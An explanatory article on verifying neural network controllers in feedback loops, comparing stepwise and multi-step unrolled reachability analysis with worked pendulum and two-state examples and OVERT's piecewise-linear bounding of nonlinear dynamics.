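# Multi-step unrolling in the verification of neural network controllers

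## Neural controllers in a feedback loop and the sets of states they can reach

Multi-step unrolling is a technique for proving that a system controlled by a neural network stays safe for a given length of time. The network reads the state of a physical system, such as a drone or a car, and computes a control input. The physical system moves, the network reads the new state, and the loop repeats. The states the system can reach after ten rounds depend on what happened in the first nine, so a proof about the tenth must account for those rounds too. Unrolling chains copies of the loop, one per round, into a single computation and bounds that computation as a whole. The alternative is to bound one round, which gives a set of possible states, and then use that set as the starting point for the next round.

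Such proofs matter because neural networks now control real machines. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) cites drone racing and autonomous driving as examples. Simulation can find faults in these systems but cannot show that there are none, and *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason for using formal proof. Checking the network alone is also not enough, because a controller can keep its torque within the permitted range at every state and still tip the machine over within thirty steps.

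### The loop, and a pendulum as an example

A neural feedback system is a discrete-time system whose control input at each step comes from a neural network that reads the current state. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) lists two other names for the same thing, neural feedback loop and neural network control system. The physical part is the plant, and an update equation f describes it. Writing x(t) for the state at step t and c for the network, the whole loop is

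x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(x(t))).

Sidrane and colleagues use an inverted pendulum, a weight on a rod that a motor must hold upright. The state has two numbers, the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. The control input u is the torque at the pivot. With a mass of 0.5, a rod length of 0.5, a gravitational constant of 1.0 and a time step of 0.1, their update equations come to

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 ω(t)

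ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.2 sin θ(t) + 0.8 u(t).

If the pendulum leans at 1.1 radians with velocity 0.1 and the network outputs a torque of −1, the next angle is 1.11 and the next velocity is about −0.52. The torque affects the velocity first and the angle one step later. The smaller of the two controllers in these experiments has two hidden layers of 25 neurons each, and Sidrane and colleagues trained it to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard method of optimal control.

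Many definitions add a disturbance, so one state has many possible successors. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the next state as x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ, where F gives the plant's own rate of change, the matrix B distributes the control inputs over the state variables, δ is the time step, and the disturbance ε may be any value in a fixed set.

### Reachable sets and boxes

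A verifier starts from a set of initial states rather than a single state, and is used to find the reachable set at each step, meaning all the states the system can be in at that step. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) defines these sets recursively. The reachable set at step 0 is the initial set, and the reachable set at step t+1 consists of the states the loop can reach in one step from the reachable set at step t.

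Exact reachable sets cannot be computed for most systems of interest. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a neural-network control system reaches a target set, even when the plant is trivial and the network has only three inputs and three outputs. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes safety as undecidable for nonlinear plants even over a bounded time interval, so it uses an approximation that errs in only one direction.

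That approximation is an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and may contain other states. The simplest shape for it is a box, with one interval for each state variable. To find the smallest box at a given step, a verifier minimises and maximises each state variable. This requires solving 2n optimisation problems for a system with n state variables, or four for the pendulum.

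The pendulum shows where the extra states come from. Sidrane and colleagues start it in the box with θ between 1 and 1.2 and ω between 0 and 0.2. Suppose the verifier uses only the fact that the network's torque lies between −2 and 2. After one step, θ lies between 1.0 and 1.22 and ω between −1.44 and 1.99, rounding outwards. This box contains the corner θ = 1.22, ω = −1.44, but the pendulum cannot reach it. An angle of 1.22 requires a start at θ = 1.2 and ω = 0.2, and from there even the strongest negative torque only lowers the velocity to about −1.21. A box bounds each variable separately, so it cannot exclude the combination of a large angle and a very negative velocity.

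The calculation is also loose because it allows every torque from −2 to 2 at every state, whereas the network gives exactly one torque at each. Everett and colleagues consider this far too conservative and keep the relation between state and control input in their own bounds.

A method is sound if the sets it returns always contain the true reachable sets, so that it never certifies an unsafe system. A method that returns the set of all conceivable states at every step is sound but useless. The difficulty is in keeping the sets tight as well, with a tolerable amount of computation. Soundness is also easy to lose, as Sidrane and colleagues point out: if an engineer replaces the plant with a model fitted to data, and the model errs in both directions, a proof about the model does not carry over to the plant.

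### Reach and avoid properties

The properties in this field cover a finite horizon of T steps, where T is fixed. An avoid property requires that no trajectory enters the unsafe set at any step up to T, and the unsafe set may change from step to step. For the pendulum, Sidrane and colleagues require θ ≥ −0.2167 at each of the first 25 steps. This limit is a little over 12 degrees past the vertical, though they round it to 15. In temporal logic notation, they write G for "at all steps in the range" and F for "at some step in the range", so the pendulum's property is a G property.

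A reach property, which is of the F kind, requires every trajectory to enter a goal set at some step within the horizon, though different trajectories may arrive at different steps. The usual set-based test is stricter because it requires the whole over-approximation to lie inside the goal set at a single step. Passing the test proves the property, but a system can have the property and fail the test if its fast trajectories leave the goal set before the slow ones arrive.

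Instead of computing sets, a verifier can search for a trajectory that breaks the property. If no such trajectory exists, the property holds.

### What an overlap with the unsafe set proves

The over-approximation at each step contains the true reachable set. If it contains no unsafe states, then neither does the true reachable set, and the system is safe at that step, however loose the over-approximation is.

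If the over-approximation only partly overlaps the unsafe set, we cannot conclude that the system is safe or unsafe, because the states in the overlap may be reachable or may be slack, like the corner of the box above. If the over-approximation lies entirely inside the unsafe set, every trajectory is unsafe at that step.

This happens in practice with safe systems. Sidrane and colleagues tested NNV, an existing tool that they had to extend to discrete-time systems, on the pendulum. NNV finished in 483 seconds, but its sets were too loose to prove the property. Their own tool, OVERT, proved it for the same pendulum and controller in 99 seconds. For the first 20 steps, the dimensions of NNV's sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude larger than those of OVERT's.

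Over-approximations can also refute a reach property. In another of their benchmarks, a car starts about 10.5 units from a goal near the origin and has ten steps to get there. The over-approximations never touched the goal set, so no trajectory from the starting box arrives in time. At its initial speed of about 1.5, the car would cover only about 3 units in ten steps of 0.2. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues later gave the car 50 steps from the same starting box.

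A direct search finds violating trajectories of the approximated system, so a trajectory it finds may be a spurious counterexample, a violation that exists in the over-approximation but not in the system itself. Sidrane and colleagues suggest running the original system from the same starting state. If that run also breaks the property, the counterexample is real. If the run stays safe, it is still unknown whether the property holds, because another starting state may lead to a failure.

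### The ReLU and its triangle

Most of the controllers in this literature use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as their only nonlinear operation. Each neuron computes its pre-activation y, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, y). The neuron is called active when y is positive, so that it outputs y, and inactive when y is negative, so that it outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons are active, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant.

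Over a set of states, a neuron's pre-activation has a range [l, u]. If the range does not cross zero, the neuron is stable over that set, and one linear case covers it exactly. Three made-up neurons illustrate this over the pendulum's starting box. The first has pre-activation θ + ω, with range [1, 1.4], so it is always active. The second has pre-activation ω − θ, with range [−1.2, −0.8], so it is always inactive. The third has pre-activation 2θ − ω − 2, with range [−0.2, 0.4], so it is unstable, meaning that some starting states activate it and others do not.

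Unstable neurons make exact analysis computationally demanding. The small pendulum controller has 50 ReLUs, which allow up to 2^50 combinations of cases in a single step, though many of them never occur, and 25 chained copies contain 1,250 ReLUs. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be integers, can represent both cases of a ReLU exactly, but solving it requires a search over the cases. A relaxation requires less computation because it uses a looser constraint that every true input-output pair of the neuron satisfies.

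The standard one is the triangle relaxation. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives it as three inequalities. For a neuron with l below 0 and u above 0, the output z satisfies

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities amount to z ≥ max(0, y). The third keeps z on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this line between l and u. Together the three inequalities enclose a triangle with the ReLU along its two lower edges. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes this triangle as the convex hull of the unstable ReLU, which means that no convex relaxation of a single neuron is tighter. It also notes that relaxations which treat several neurons jointly can be tighter. Recent tools, including the one in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal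 Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), still use the same upper line.

The triangle is loosest at y = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). This upper limit is about 0.13 for the third neuron above, 0.5 for a range of [−1, 1], and 1 for [−2, 2]. The area of the triangle is −ul/2, so doubling both l and u quadruples it.

The values of l and u must be found before the triangle can be drawn, and tighter values give a smaller triangle. Ehlers obtains first values by interval arithmetic, pushing the input ranges through the network layer by layer. He then solves the resulting linear problems for tighter ranges, draws smaller triangles from them, and can repeat the process. In a feedback loop, l and u also depend on the triangles from earlier steps. A loose set of states at one step widens the neuron ranges at the next, which leaves more neurons unstable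 and makes the triangles larger, and the set of states after that is looser as a result.

A relaxed network over-approximates the original, so its guarantee is one-sided. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) applies the triangle relaxation to image classifiers, where a small change to an image can change its label. The test flags every image whose label can be changed this way, within the size of change it covers, but it may also flag some harmless images.

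### Discrete time and continuous time

All of these proofs concern the discrete-time model. The real pendulum obeys a differential equation, and the update equations above approximate it with Euler's method, which holds the rates of change fixed during each step. The resulting error is significant here. If the pendulum starts at θ = 1 and ω = 0 with a torque of −1 throughout the first step, the Euler model leaves the angle at exactly 1.0, but under the differential equation it falls to about 0.97. This is outside the interval from 1.0 to 1.22, which contains every angle the discrete model can reach after one step, whatever the network outputs.

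To extend a proof to the continuous system, a verifier has to bound two further quantities. *A Generalized Hybrid Hoare Logic* (2023), which presents a logic for programs that interact with continuous processes, separates the difference between the true solution and the Euler solution at the sampling times from the system's behaviour between those times. Shortening the step can make the first quantity arbitrarily small, but covering the same period then takes more steps, which makes the unrolled computation longer.

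Other methods work on the differential equation directly. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) holds the control input constant over each interval, as a digital controller does, and encloses the plant's motion over the whole interval. Tools for continuous plants have a separate yearly comparison, most recently by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The choice of model affects the outcome even there. Manzanas Lopez (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 AINNCS*, traces disagreements between tools on the single pendulum to one tool's different abstraction of the problem. Sidrane and colleagues call a continuous system and its discretised version "fundamentally different", so they declined to compare OVERT with Sherlock and Verisig, which are for continuous-time systems.

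## Bounding one step at a time and bounding the whole horizon

The function h(x, w) gives the next state of the closed loop, network and plant together, when the current state is x and the disturbance is w. Stepwise analysis bounds h one step at a time, while unrolled analysis bounds several composed copies of h together.

### Definitions and names

Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, put both options in the same notation. Let P be any procedure that takes a function and a set of inputs and returns a set containing every possible output. Let X be the initial set, W the set of possible disturbances, and S(t) the set that the verifier computes for step t. Stepwise analysis computes

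S(0) = X,  S(t+1) = P(h, S(t) × W).

Unrolled analysis computes

S(t) = P(hᵗ, X × W × … × W),

where hᵗ is h composed with itself t times and W appears t times, once for each step. Both are sound because P never leaves out a possible output. To obtain a set for every step up to T, an unrolled analysis needs T computations of growing length, all of them starting from X.

The papers use several names for these two methods. Sidrane and colleagues call stepwise analysis "concrete" and unrolled analysis "symbolic". A concrete set is written out in numbers, such as 1.56 ≤ x ≤ 4.67, whereas the symbolic approach represents the intermediate states only implicitly, as solutions of a system of constraints. Chen and colleagues prefer "recursive" and "one-shot", and note that one-shot is the same as OVERT's symbolic approach. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification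 of Neural Feedback Loops*, use "one-step" as another word for concrete. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, define a concrete computation as one that contains a single copy of the update function, and a symbolic computation as one that contains several. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses the same names for the reverse problem, where the verifier starts from a final set and looks for the states that lead into it.

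"Concretize" has two meanings in this literature. Sidrane and colleagues use it to mean computing an explicit set, which usually serves as a new starting point. In work on bound propagation, including that of Akinwande and colleagues, it also means evaluating a linear bound over the input set to get a number. An unrolled analysis also concretizes in this second sense when it reports its result.

An unrolled analysis can start from any earlier set S(s), not just the one at step 0, and join t − s copies of the loop. With a single copy, it becomes stepwise analysis. OVERT's one-step procedure, for example, is its symbolic procedure called with a length of one.

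### The unrolled graph

The joined copies form a computation graph, in which each node performs one operation and passes its result to later nodes. Akinwande and colleagues define it for a horizon of T steps. The input nodes are the initial state x(0) and the disturbances ε(0) to ε(T−1), and they are followed by T subgraphs, one per time step. In the subgraph for step t, a copy of the controller takes x(t) as input, and other nodes compute the plant's own rates of change from x(t). A linear layer then adds the two contributions and the disturbance to x(t) to give x(t+1), which the next subgraph takes as its state.

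The physical system is a loop, but this graph has no cycles because x(1) and x(2) are separate nodes, so it has the form of an ordinary feed-forward computation. Chen and colleagues treat the whole graph as one large neural network, with the initial state and the disturbances as inputs and x(T) as output, which lets them apply existing network verifiers. The plant in their systems is also a neural network. With a physical plant, the verifier must also handle the plant's equations.

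All copies of the controller have the same weights, but their neurons take different values. A neuron that is active for every possible state at step 3 may be inactive for every possible state at step 8. The verifier therefore needs separate variables and ranges for each copy.

Each copy also needs its own disturbance input, because wind can push a drone left at one step and right at the next. If a single disturbance node fed all the copies, the graph would describe only disturbances that stay constant for the whole run, and a proof about it would not cover changing wind.

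*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) builds a larger graph of this kind for controllers that steer by camera. Nobody can write down the exact set of images a camera might produce in a given state, so the paper replaces the camera with a generator network. The generator takes the state and a few numbers that represent the surroundings, such as the weather, and produces an image. Each step of the graph contains the generator, the controller and the plant, with new numbers for the surroundings. A proof covers the images the generator can produce, which may differ from those of the real camera.

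### A two-state example

A small made-up system shows how the two analyses can differ. It has two state variables and no disturbance:

x1(t+1) = x1(t) − x2(t)

x2(t+1) = ReLU(x1(t)).

The controller is a single ReLU that reads x1. The plant stores the controller's output in x2 and subtracts it from x1 one step later. Initially x1 lies in [0, 1] and x2 is 0.

The state starts at (a, 0), where a is the initial value of x1. The first update leaves x1 at a, because x2 is still 0, and sets x2 to ReLU(a) = a. The second update subtracts x2 from x1, so x1 becomes exactly 0 for every starting state. The third update gives x1 = −a and x2 = 0, and the state doesn't change after that.

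A stepwise analysis with boxes gives much wider ranges.

| Step | True state | True range of x1 | Stepwise range of x1 | Stepwise range of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (a, 0) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 |
| 1 | (a, a) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | (0, a) | 0 | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | (−a, 0) | [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 4 | (−a, 0) | [−1, 0] | [−3, 1] | [0, 1] |

At step 1 both ranges are correct. The true states lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but the box contains the whole square around it. The corner (0, 1) leads to x1 = −1 at step 2, and the corner (1, 0) leads to x1 = 1. The system cannot reach either corner. From then on the box always allows x2 = 1, so the lower end of the range for x1 falls by one at each step. At step 10 the range is [−9, 1].

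A better one-step procedure would not help, because each of these boxes is already the smallest one that contains all successors of the box before it. The bounds are loose because the verifier also bounds the successors of states that never occur. This is known as the wrapping effect, which Rober and How describe as taking over-approximations of over-approximations.

In the unrolled analysis, the verifier keeps the equations for all the steps and looks for the smallest and largest x1 that satisfy them together. For step 3 the equations are

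x1(1) = x1(0),  x2(1) = ReLU(x1(0))

x1(2) = x1(1) − x2(1),  x2(2) = ReLU(x1(1))

x1(3) = x1(2) − x2(2).

Since x1(0) is never negative, x1(1) and x2(1) both equal x1(0). Then x1(2) = 0, x2(2) = x1(0) and x1(3) = −x1(0). The minimum of x1(3) is −1 and the maximum is 0, which is the true range.

Suppose the safety claim is that x1 never falls below −1.5 during the first four steps. The unrolled analysis proves this. The stepwise analysis fails at step 3, where its box extends to −2, because an overlap with the unsafe set neither proves nor disproves the claim. Both analyses prove the weaker claim that x1 stays above −3.5 for four steps. But the stepwise range at step 5 is [−4, 1], so proving that claim over a longer horizon would require the unrolled analysis.

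Another way to repair the example is to record more than a box. If the verifier also bounds the difference x1 − x2 at each step, it computes a difference of 0 at step 1, and all the later ranges are exact. Chen and colleagues saw a similar improvement on an oscillator model, where using eight bounding lines instead of four shrank the gap between the stepwise and unrolled sets. They add that good directions for such bounds are hard to find when the system has many state variables.

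Splitting the initial set also helps. If the verifier treats [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] separately, the combined range for x1 at step 3 shrinks from [−2, 1] to [−1.5, 0.5], which is just enough to prove the claim. At step 4 the range is [−2, 0.5], and the proof fails again. Finer splits would extend the proof to more steps, but Rober and How point out that the method scales poorly with the number of state variables.

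### Forgotten relations and relaxed functions

The example treats every ReLU exactly, so all of its looseness comes from lost relations between variables. The box at step 1 does not preserve the fact that x1 and x2 are equal. Relaxation is a separate source of error, introduced by bounding ReLUs with triangles or the sine in the pendulum's equations with straight lines above and below it.

Exact unrolling avoids the error caused by losing relations between state variables at intermediate steps, because the verifier does not enclose the reachable states in a box at those steps. The final box can still be loose. At step 1 of the example, the unrolled and stepwise analyses produce the same square, but the unrolled analysis does not start later steps from it.

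Relaxation error remains because a mixed-integer program can represent the ReLUs of the pendulum's controller exactly, but not the sine. The solver therefore works with an approximation of the sine in every copy of the plant. Each copy adds some error, and error in an early angle carries through to the later ones.

Even so, the relations that a box discards can determine whether a proof succeeds. Sidrane and colleagues analyzed the pendulum both ways, with the same treatment of the sine. Boxes computed one step at a time were too loose to prove the limit on the angle, but joining up to ten steps before computing a new box was enough to prove it.

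A verifier can also forget relations within a single step, as in the pendulum calculation that allowed every torque at every state. Cai and colleagues describe the same fault in earlier work on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The update for its heading error is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (v/L) Δt tan φ(t),

where φ is the steering angle and v, L and Δt are constants. The earlier method first found an interval for φ over a whole cell of states. It then combined the largest heading error with the largest steering angle, whether or not the controller ever chooses that angle at that heading. Cai and colleagues call the resulting looseness one-step error, and avoid much of it by analysing the plant and the networks as one function.

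They use "multi-step error" for the error added between steps when the method covers each set with cells of a fixed grid before continuing. In their illustration, the exact set at step 2 is smaller than three cells, but the earlier method marks nine cells as reachable. Unrolling reduces this error because the verifier returns to the grid less often. On the taxiing problem, the earlier method settles on a set 175% larger than theirs. That figure reflects both changes together, so it does not show how much unrolling alone contributes.

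If the analysis is exact, the unrolled box is the smallest possible, so no stepwise box can be tighter. This may not hold if the analysis uses relaxation. Chen and colleagues prove that unrolling is never looser for a broad class of verifiers, but they give a case outside that class in which the stepwise boxes are tighter.

### Preliminary ranges

Unrolling still requires stepwise analysis, because the relaxations need preliminary ranges for their inputs. The triangle relaxation of a neuron at step 7 requires limits on its pre-activation at that step, and the linear bounds on sin θ require limits on θ.

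A preliminary range must contain every value the pre-activation can take, but it may be wider than necessary. If a neuron's pre-activation y can reach 2 but the verifier uses the range [−1, 1], the upper side of the triangle is z ≤ (y + 1)/2, where z is the neuron's output. At y = 2 this allows an output of at most 1.5, but the real output is 2. The relaxation excludes a real behaviour of the network, so a proof based on it would be invalid. Any over-approximation of the true range avoids this error, and stepwise analysis produces one with little computation.

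Sidrane and colleagues interleave the two analyses. At each step, OVERT

- relaxes the plant over the current box and adds the result to the relaxations from earlier steps;
- asks, with all of these relaxations joined, whether the system can break the property at this step, starting from the original initial set;
- computes the next box from the current one, for use as the range of the next relaxation.

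OVERT builds its relaxations over the boxes, but it still computes the answer from the joined steps. The mixed-integer encoding of the controller also requires a range for every neuron. OVERT gets these ranges from a separate method, which bounds how much the network's values can change when its input changes by a given amount.

Akinwande and colleagues make one stepwise pass over the horizon and use its boxes to size the relaxations of both the plant and the controller. They compare this with using interval arithmetic to find initial ranges inside a single network. For their linear-programming experiments, Chen and colleagues instead have the verifier compute the neuron ranges inductively, using ranges found earlier in the graph to help determine later ones.

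Ranges computed one step at a time are too wide when the boxes drop relations between variables, and they can loosen an unrolled analysis even if it never uses those boxes as starting sets. In the two-state example, x1 is always 0 at step 2, but the stepwise box gives [−1, 1]. With exact ReLUs, this does not affect the result, because an exact encoding excludes the impossible values whatever the range. With relaxed ReLUs, the verifier would use a triangle with a gap of 0.5 at y = 0, although the true range needs no triangle.

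A wide preliminary range can leave the verifier with no finite bound. The taxiing equation contains tan φ, where φ is the steering angle, and tan φ is unbounded near φ = ±π/2. Cai and colleagues warn that if the preliminary range for φ extends beyond these values, bound propagation can return infinite bounds, even when the real angle stays well between −π/2 and π/2.

### Computing a set or looking for a violation

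A verifier can use the unrolled graph to compute a reachable set or to check directly whether a violation is possible. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) lists both as common ways to check reach and avoid properties. In the direct approach, the verifier encodes the property as extra layers at the end of the graph and checks whether any input satisfies all the constraints.

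Asking directly whether the system can reach an unsafe state can prove safety when a bounding set cannot. Suppose that in the two-state example a state is unsafe when x1 − x2 is at least 0.5. At step 1 the tightest box is the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], which contains the unsafe corner (1, 0). Unrolling does not help, because the final result is still a box. A feasibility query adds the condition x1(1) − x2(1) ≥ 0.5 to the system's equations. Those equations force x1(1) and x2(1) to be equal, so there is no solution and the system is safe at step 1.

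To answer the query, OVERT also solves just one problem and only has to determine whether a solution exists, whereas computing a box requires solving two optimisation problems per state variable. On the pendulum, the feasibility queries took 77 seconds in total, compared with 99 for the reachable sets. On a four-variable benchmark, a cart that a rotating weight moves back and forth, they took 79 seconds compared with 232. In these runs, the feasibility queries always started from the initial set, while the set computation restarted from an explicit box every few steps.

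Sidrane and colleagues still find explicit sets useful. A set shows an engineer how the system moves, and it can serve as a new starting point when the joined computation becomes too large. Engineers can also check the same set against several properties, whereas a feasibility query answers one question about one step.

Either kind of question also works with a single copy of the loop. In the two-state example, a verifier could start from the stepwise box at step 2 and check whether x1 can fall below −1.5 at step 3. It can from x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, a state in the box that the system never reaches. The solution also contains no initial state from which to run the real system as a check, whereas a solution found on the full unrolled graph includes one, along with a disturbance for every step.

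## Replacing nonlinear dynamics with piecewise-linear relations

Solvers for ReLU networks accept linear constraints and piecewise-linear ones such as max(0, y). The pendulum's update also contains sin θ, and a car's update contains its speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading. A verifier has to replace these nonlinear terms before it can pass several joined steps to such a solver. OVERT encloses each term between two piecewise-linear bounds. Sidrane and colleagues designed it for update equations built from polynomials, sines, cosines, exponentials and piecewise-linear functions, a class they say covers the typical systems of classical mechanics.

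### Rewriting the update equation

A function of one variable is much easier to bound than a function of several, so OVERT first splits the update equation into smaller ones. Sidrane and colleagues illustrate this with f = sin(x² + y − log z), where x, y and z each lie between 1 and 2. OVERT introduces a new variable for each intermediate result:

a = x²

b = a + y

c = log z

d = b − c

f = sin d

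These equations are still exact. The ones for b and d are linear and stay as they are. Each of the other three contains a nonlinear function of one variable, and OVERT needs the range of that variable to bound the function. The variable a lies between 1 and 4 and c between 0 and 0.70, so d, the input to the sine, lies between 1.3 and 6.

A product of two variables needs an extra step. OVERT uses the identity

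x y = exp(log x + log y),

whose right-hand side contains only a sum and functions of one variable. Division works the same way, with a minus sign between the logarithms. But logarithms require positive inputs, and a velocity or an angle can be zero or negative. OVERT therefore rescales and shifts each factor so that it lies between ξ and 1 + ξ, where ξ is a small positive constant. If x and y already lie between 0 and 1, the shifted factors are p = x + ξ and q = y + ξ, and

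x y = p q − ξ p − ξ q + ξ².

Only p q still needs the logarithms, because the other terms are linear. Rescaling a factor from another range also adds only linear terms. However, this replaces one product with two logarithms and an exponential, each with its own approximation error. A very small ξ makes this worse because the logarithm is steep near zero. With ξ = 0.01, the logarithm ranges from −4.6 to about 0, and OVERT needs more segments to approximate it closely.

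### Secants on one side

A function is convex where its graph curves upwards, like x², and concave where it curves downwards, like sin x between 0 and π. OVERT divides each function's input range where the curvature changes sign and bounds each part separately.

A secant is the straight line joining two points on a graph. Between those points it lies above a convex function, so one secant over the whole range [a, b] is already a valid upper bound. To get a tighter one, OVERT uses n shorter secants that meet at breakpoints a = x_0 < x_1 < … < x_n = b, and it places the breakpoints so that the area between the bound and the function is as small as possible. The area under the secants is a sum of trapezoids,

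Σ ½ (f(x_(i−1)) + f(x_i)) (x_i − x_(i−1)).

Each inner breakpoint x_i appears in two of these trapezoids. Setting the derivative with respect to x_i to zero gives

f'(x_i) = (f(x_(i+1)) − f(x_(i−1))) / (x_(i+1) − x_(i−1)).

In other words, the slope of the function at each breakpoint must equal the slope of the line joining the two neighbouring breakpoints.

For x² on [0, 1], a single secant is the line y = x, and the gap x − x² is largest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.25. With two secants, the condition becomes 2x_1 = 1, so the breakpoint is 0.5. The bound runs from (0, 0) through (0.5, 0.25) to (1, 1), and the largest gap falls to 0.0625. For x² the condition always gives evenly spaced breakpoints, so the largest gap with n secants is 1/(4n²).

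Other functions need unevenly spaced breakpoints. The sine is concave between 0 and π/2, so its secants there lie below it and form the lower bound. When OVERT uses two secants, it puts the breakpoint at 0.881, where the sine has the same slope (0.637) as the line from (0, 0) to (π/2, 1).

Sidrane and colleagues call their bounds optimally tight, meaning that the area is the smallest possible for one function, over one range, with a given number of segments. They derive the condition above and report from experience that its solutions are always minima, but they do not prove this. Soundness does not depend on whether they are, because every secant of a convex function is a valid upper bound. If the numerical solver misplaces a breakpoint, the bound is looser than it could be but still correct.

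### Tangents on the other side

The lower bound of a convex function consists of tangents, since a tangent never rises above the function. If a single tangent covers a fixed interval, the one that touches at the midpoint leaves the least area between itself and the function. The area under a line is its height at the midpoint times the width of the interval, so the best tangent is the one that is highest at the midpoint. No tangent can be higher there than the function, and the tangent at the midpoint reaches that height.

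With several tangents, OVERT again chooses the breakpoints that minimise the area, which places each breakpoint where two neighbouring tangents cross. For x² on [0, 1], the tangents would touch the curve at 0.25 and 0.75 and cross at 0.5. The largest gap would be 0.0625, the same as for two secants.

OVERT also requires the first and last tangents of this bound to touch the function at the ends of the interval. Otherwise, the bound would have a jump where the curvature changes sign, because it switches there from secants to tangents. With this requirement, two tangents on x² must touch it at 0 and 1, which raises the largest gap back to 0.25. A third tangent, at 0.5, brings the gap back down to 0.0625. So the continuous bound needs one more segment for the same accuracy.

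If the solver finds poor breakpoints here, neighbouring tangents may not meet. OVERT then takes the lower of their two values at the breakpoint for a lower bound, or the higher for an upper bound, which keeps the result sound.

Rounding errors in computer arithmetic could also put a bound that touches the function slightly on the wrong side of it. OVERT therefore raises every upper bound and lowers every lower bound by a small margin. In the pendulum illustration the margin is 0.01, so the bounds allow sin 0 to be anything from −0.01 to 0.01.

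Finally, OVERT writes each bound as a single formula, a weighted sum of hat-shaped functions. Each hat equals 1 at one breakpoint and 0 at all the others, and its weight is the bound's value at that breakpoint. The only nonlinear operations in a hat are max and min, so a tool that can handle the controller's ReLUs can handle the plant in the same way.

### A relation in place of a function

For the pendulum, OVERT replaces sin θ(t) by a new variable v(t) and adds two inequalities. The velocity update becomes

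ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.2 v(t) + 0.8 u(t),  LB(θ(t)) ≤ v(t) ≤ UB(θ(t)),

where LB and UB are the piecewise-linear bounds. The angle update is already linear and does not change.

Suppose again that the pendulum leans at 1.1 radians with velocity 0.1 and torque −1. The true next velocity is about −0.522. The two-segment bounds in Sidrane and colleagues' illustration allow v to range from about 0.83 to 1.01, so the next velocity can range from about −0.533 to −0.498. Because these constraints permit an interval of next states rather than just one, they define a relation between the old state, the torque and the new state, not a function. Replacing an equation with such a relation is called relational abstraction.

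Relations of this kind are easy to join across steps by using the same variables for the intermediate states. Suppose the relation for step t, R_t(x, x'), holds for every state x in a domain D_t and its true successor x'. Then any real trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2), ... with each x(t) in D_t satisfies R_0(x(0), x(1)), R_1(x(1), x(2)) and so on, and therefore satisfies the joined constraints. If no solution of those constraints violates the property, no such trajectory does either.

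The converse fails because each step has its own variable v. A solver can set v to its upper bound in one step and its lower bound in the next, even if the angle barely changes. For the car, whose update uses both the sine and the cosine of the heading, the solver can also assign them values whose squares do not add up to 1.

Each step's bounds need a domain because no piecewise-linear bound with finitely many segments can stay above x² everywhere. Even for the sine, which always lies between −1 and 1, useful bounds hold only over a limited range. The pendulum's angle starts between 1 and 1.2, and the secant between those two angles is a lower bound for the sine over that range. One step later the angle can reach 1.22, where the secant's value is 0.941 but the sine is 0.939. The secant is no longer a lower bound there, so OVERT has to compute new bounds over the next box.

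A small domain also gives much tighter bounds. At an angle of 1.1, the single secant over [1, 1.2] lies about 0.004 below the sine, while the two-secant bound over [0, π/2] lies about 0.048 below it, even before OVERT subtracts the margin.

Using more segments also tightens the bounds but adds integer variables. In their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the relative error of each bound below 2%. Solving time depended much more on the controller's neurons than on these extra segments. The bounding method also works for controllers with smooth activation functions, and they tried it on a pendulum controller with 25 tanh neurons. They do not expect it to scale as well for these controllers as for ReLU networks, because each smooth activation needs its own approximation.

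### Relational abstraction in hybrid systems

The idea of replacing dynamics with a relation comes from the verification of hybrid systems, which follow a differential equation and sometimes switch to a different one. An example is a circuit whose switch closes when the voltage across a capacitor exceeds 4 volts and opens when it falls below 1 volt. *Relational Abstractions for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari, 2011) replaced each differential equation with a relation between a state and every state that the system can reach from it before it switches.

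Some simple systems have an exact relation. If x grows at rate 2 and y shrinks at rate 3, then a later state (x', y') satisfies

x' ≥ x,  (x' − x)/2 = −(y' − y)/3.

Both sides of the equation are the elapsed time, so the relation describes the motion without mentioning time.

For the circuit, Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari use inequalities such as C + 5L ≤ C₀ + 50, which applies when the switch is open and both voltages are between −10 and 10. Here C and L are the later voltages across the capacitor and the inductor, and C₀ is the capacitor's starting voltage. To prove the inequality, they first check the start, where C equals C₀ and it reduces to 5L ≤ 50, which holds because L is at most 10. They then use an automated solver to confirm that C + 5L is decreasing whenever the two sides are equal, so it can never exceed C₀ + 50.

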